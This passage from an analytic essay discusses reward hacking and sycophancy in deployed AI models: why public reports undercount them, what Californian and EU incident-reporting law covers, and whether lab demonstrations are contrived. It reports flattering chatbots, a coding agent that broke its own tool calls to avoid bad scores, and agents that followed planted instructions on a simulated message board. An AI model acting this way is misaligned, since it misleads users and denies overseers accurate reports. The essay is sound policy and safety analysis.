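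An outsider can tell roughly whether a behaviour occurs in one in a thousand replies or one in a hundred thousand, and can send the same messages to models from different companies. WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave, but public sessions such as those in SWE-chat partly fill that gap. Datasets of human choices can also show whether people prefer flattering answers, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for some kinds of question on Chatbot Arena. None of this reveals what reward a company used. Outsiders can therefore answer the first of the five questions and part of the last, but rarely those about cause.

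#### Why reports undercount

A hack becomes publicly known only if someone notices the behaviour, someone with access to the rewards connects it to them, and the company decides to publish the finding. People could notice the goblins without special training, but hacks of human approval can easily go unnoticed because people often like them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called a flattering chatbot objective.

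The known cases also depend on what companies choose to publish. Cursor described hacks it had already fixed, in an article about the benefits of its training method. OpenAI explained the goblins after its instruction against them had become public, as Gizmodo reported. A company has much less reason to describe a hack that still works, earns money or has harmed someone. The known cases are therefore probably only part of the full set, and milder on average.

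Publicity can make a known hack seem more common than it is. Users share the most extreme examples, and a few hundred screenshots are weak evidence of how often the hack occurs in a product that answers billions of messages.

#### What the law requires

Incident-reporting laws are unlikely to change this much, because lawmakers wrote them with disasters in mind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition includes injuries from a loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither a chatbot that flatters its users nor a coding agent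 that avoids bad scores by breaking its own tool calls would qualify.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Sycophancy could qualify if someone established that it contributed to such harm.

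The Act's documentation requirement is more relevant to reward hacking. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers what they designed a model to optimise for, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could use this power to ask about a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. The public has no such right, and neither law requires a company to publish its reward or to announce that a model has hacked it.

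### The dispute over contrived demonstrations

Critics of laboratory demonstrations can argue that researchers who want to show a hack can keep adjusting the model, the reward and the prompt until one appears, then publish the version that worked. If nearly any behaviour will appear after enough adjustment, its appearance tells us little about the products people use. This objection is stronger than the complaint that experiments are artificial, which is true of all experiments. Readers would need to know how many attempts failed, and papers rarely report that. For example, unpublished failures are said to have preceded Anthropic's emergent misalignment result.

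In one test of Astra, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave, and says it "repeatedly revised" the test to bring out unwanted communication between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. This is a reasonable way to find a weakness and to compare two models, but the 52% depends on when OpenAI stopped revising the test.

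A task can also leave a model with no honest way to succeed. Chandna and colleagues argue that this happened in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task.

Defenders of laboratory demonstrations can reply that a demonstration only has to show that something can happen, and that waiting for market evidence means waiting until people have been harmed. The history of sycophancy supports them. Sharma and colleagues published their findings in 2023 and the simulated-user experiment followed in 2024, yet OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o in April 2025. The simulated users were unrealistic in several ways, but the experiment identified a risk that OpenAI could have checked for with a simple test.

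Laboratory demonstrations have not always come first. No published experiment predicted the goblins or Composer's broken tool calls, since researchers can only test for problems they have imagined. OpenAI developed its test of whether agents will attack a decoy service after the attack on Hugging Face. Experiments have also demonstrated a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who reward it, but nobody has yet reported this hack in a product. It may not occur in products, or it may occur where nobody has looked.

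The critics are right that no demonstration described here supports an estimate of how many customers a hack affects. But a demonstration can still be a good reason to add a test before release, as the defenders argue, and this requires much less realism than such an estimate. A demonstration deserves more weight when the hack persists after the set-up changes, as it did with simulated users when only a few of them rewarded bad advice.

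Developers can also test laboratory methods against the market by publishing forecasts before they look at the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. Overall, their simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of that size in the categories of disallowed content. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, got 7 of the 13 right, about as many as expected by chance.
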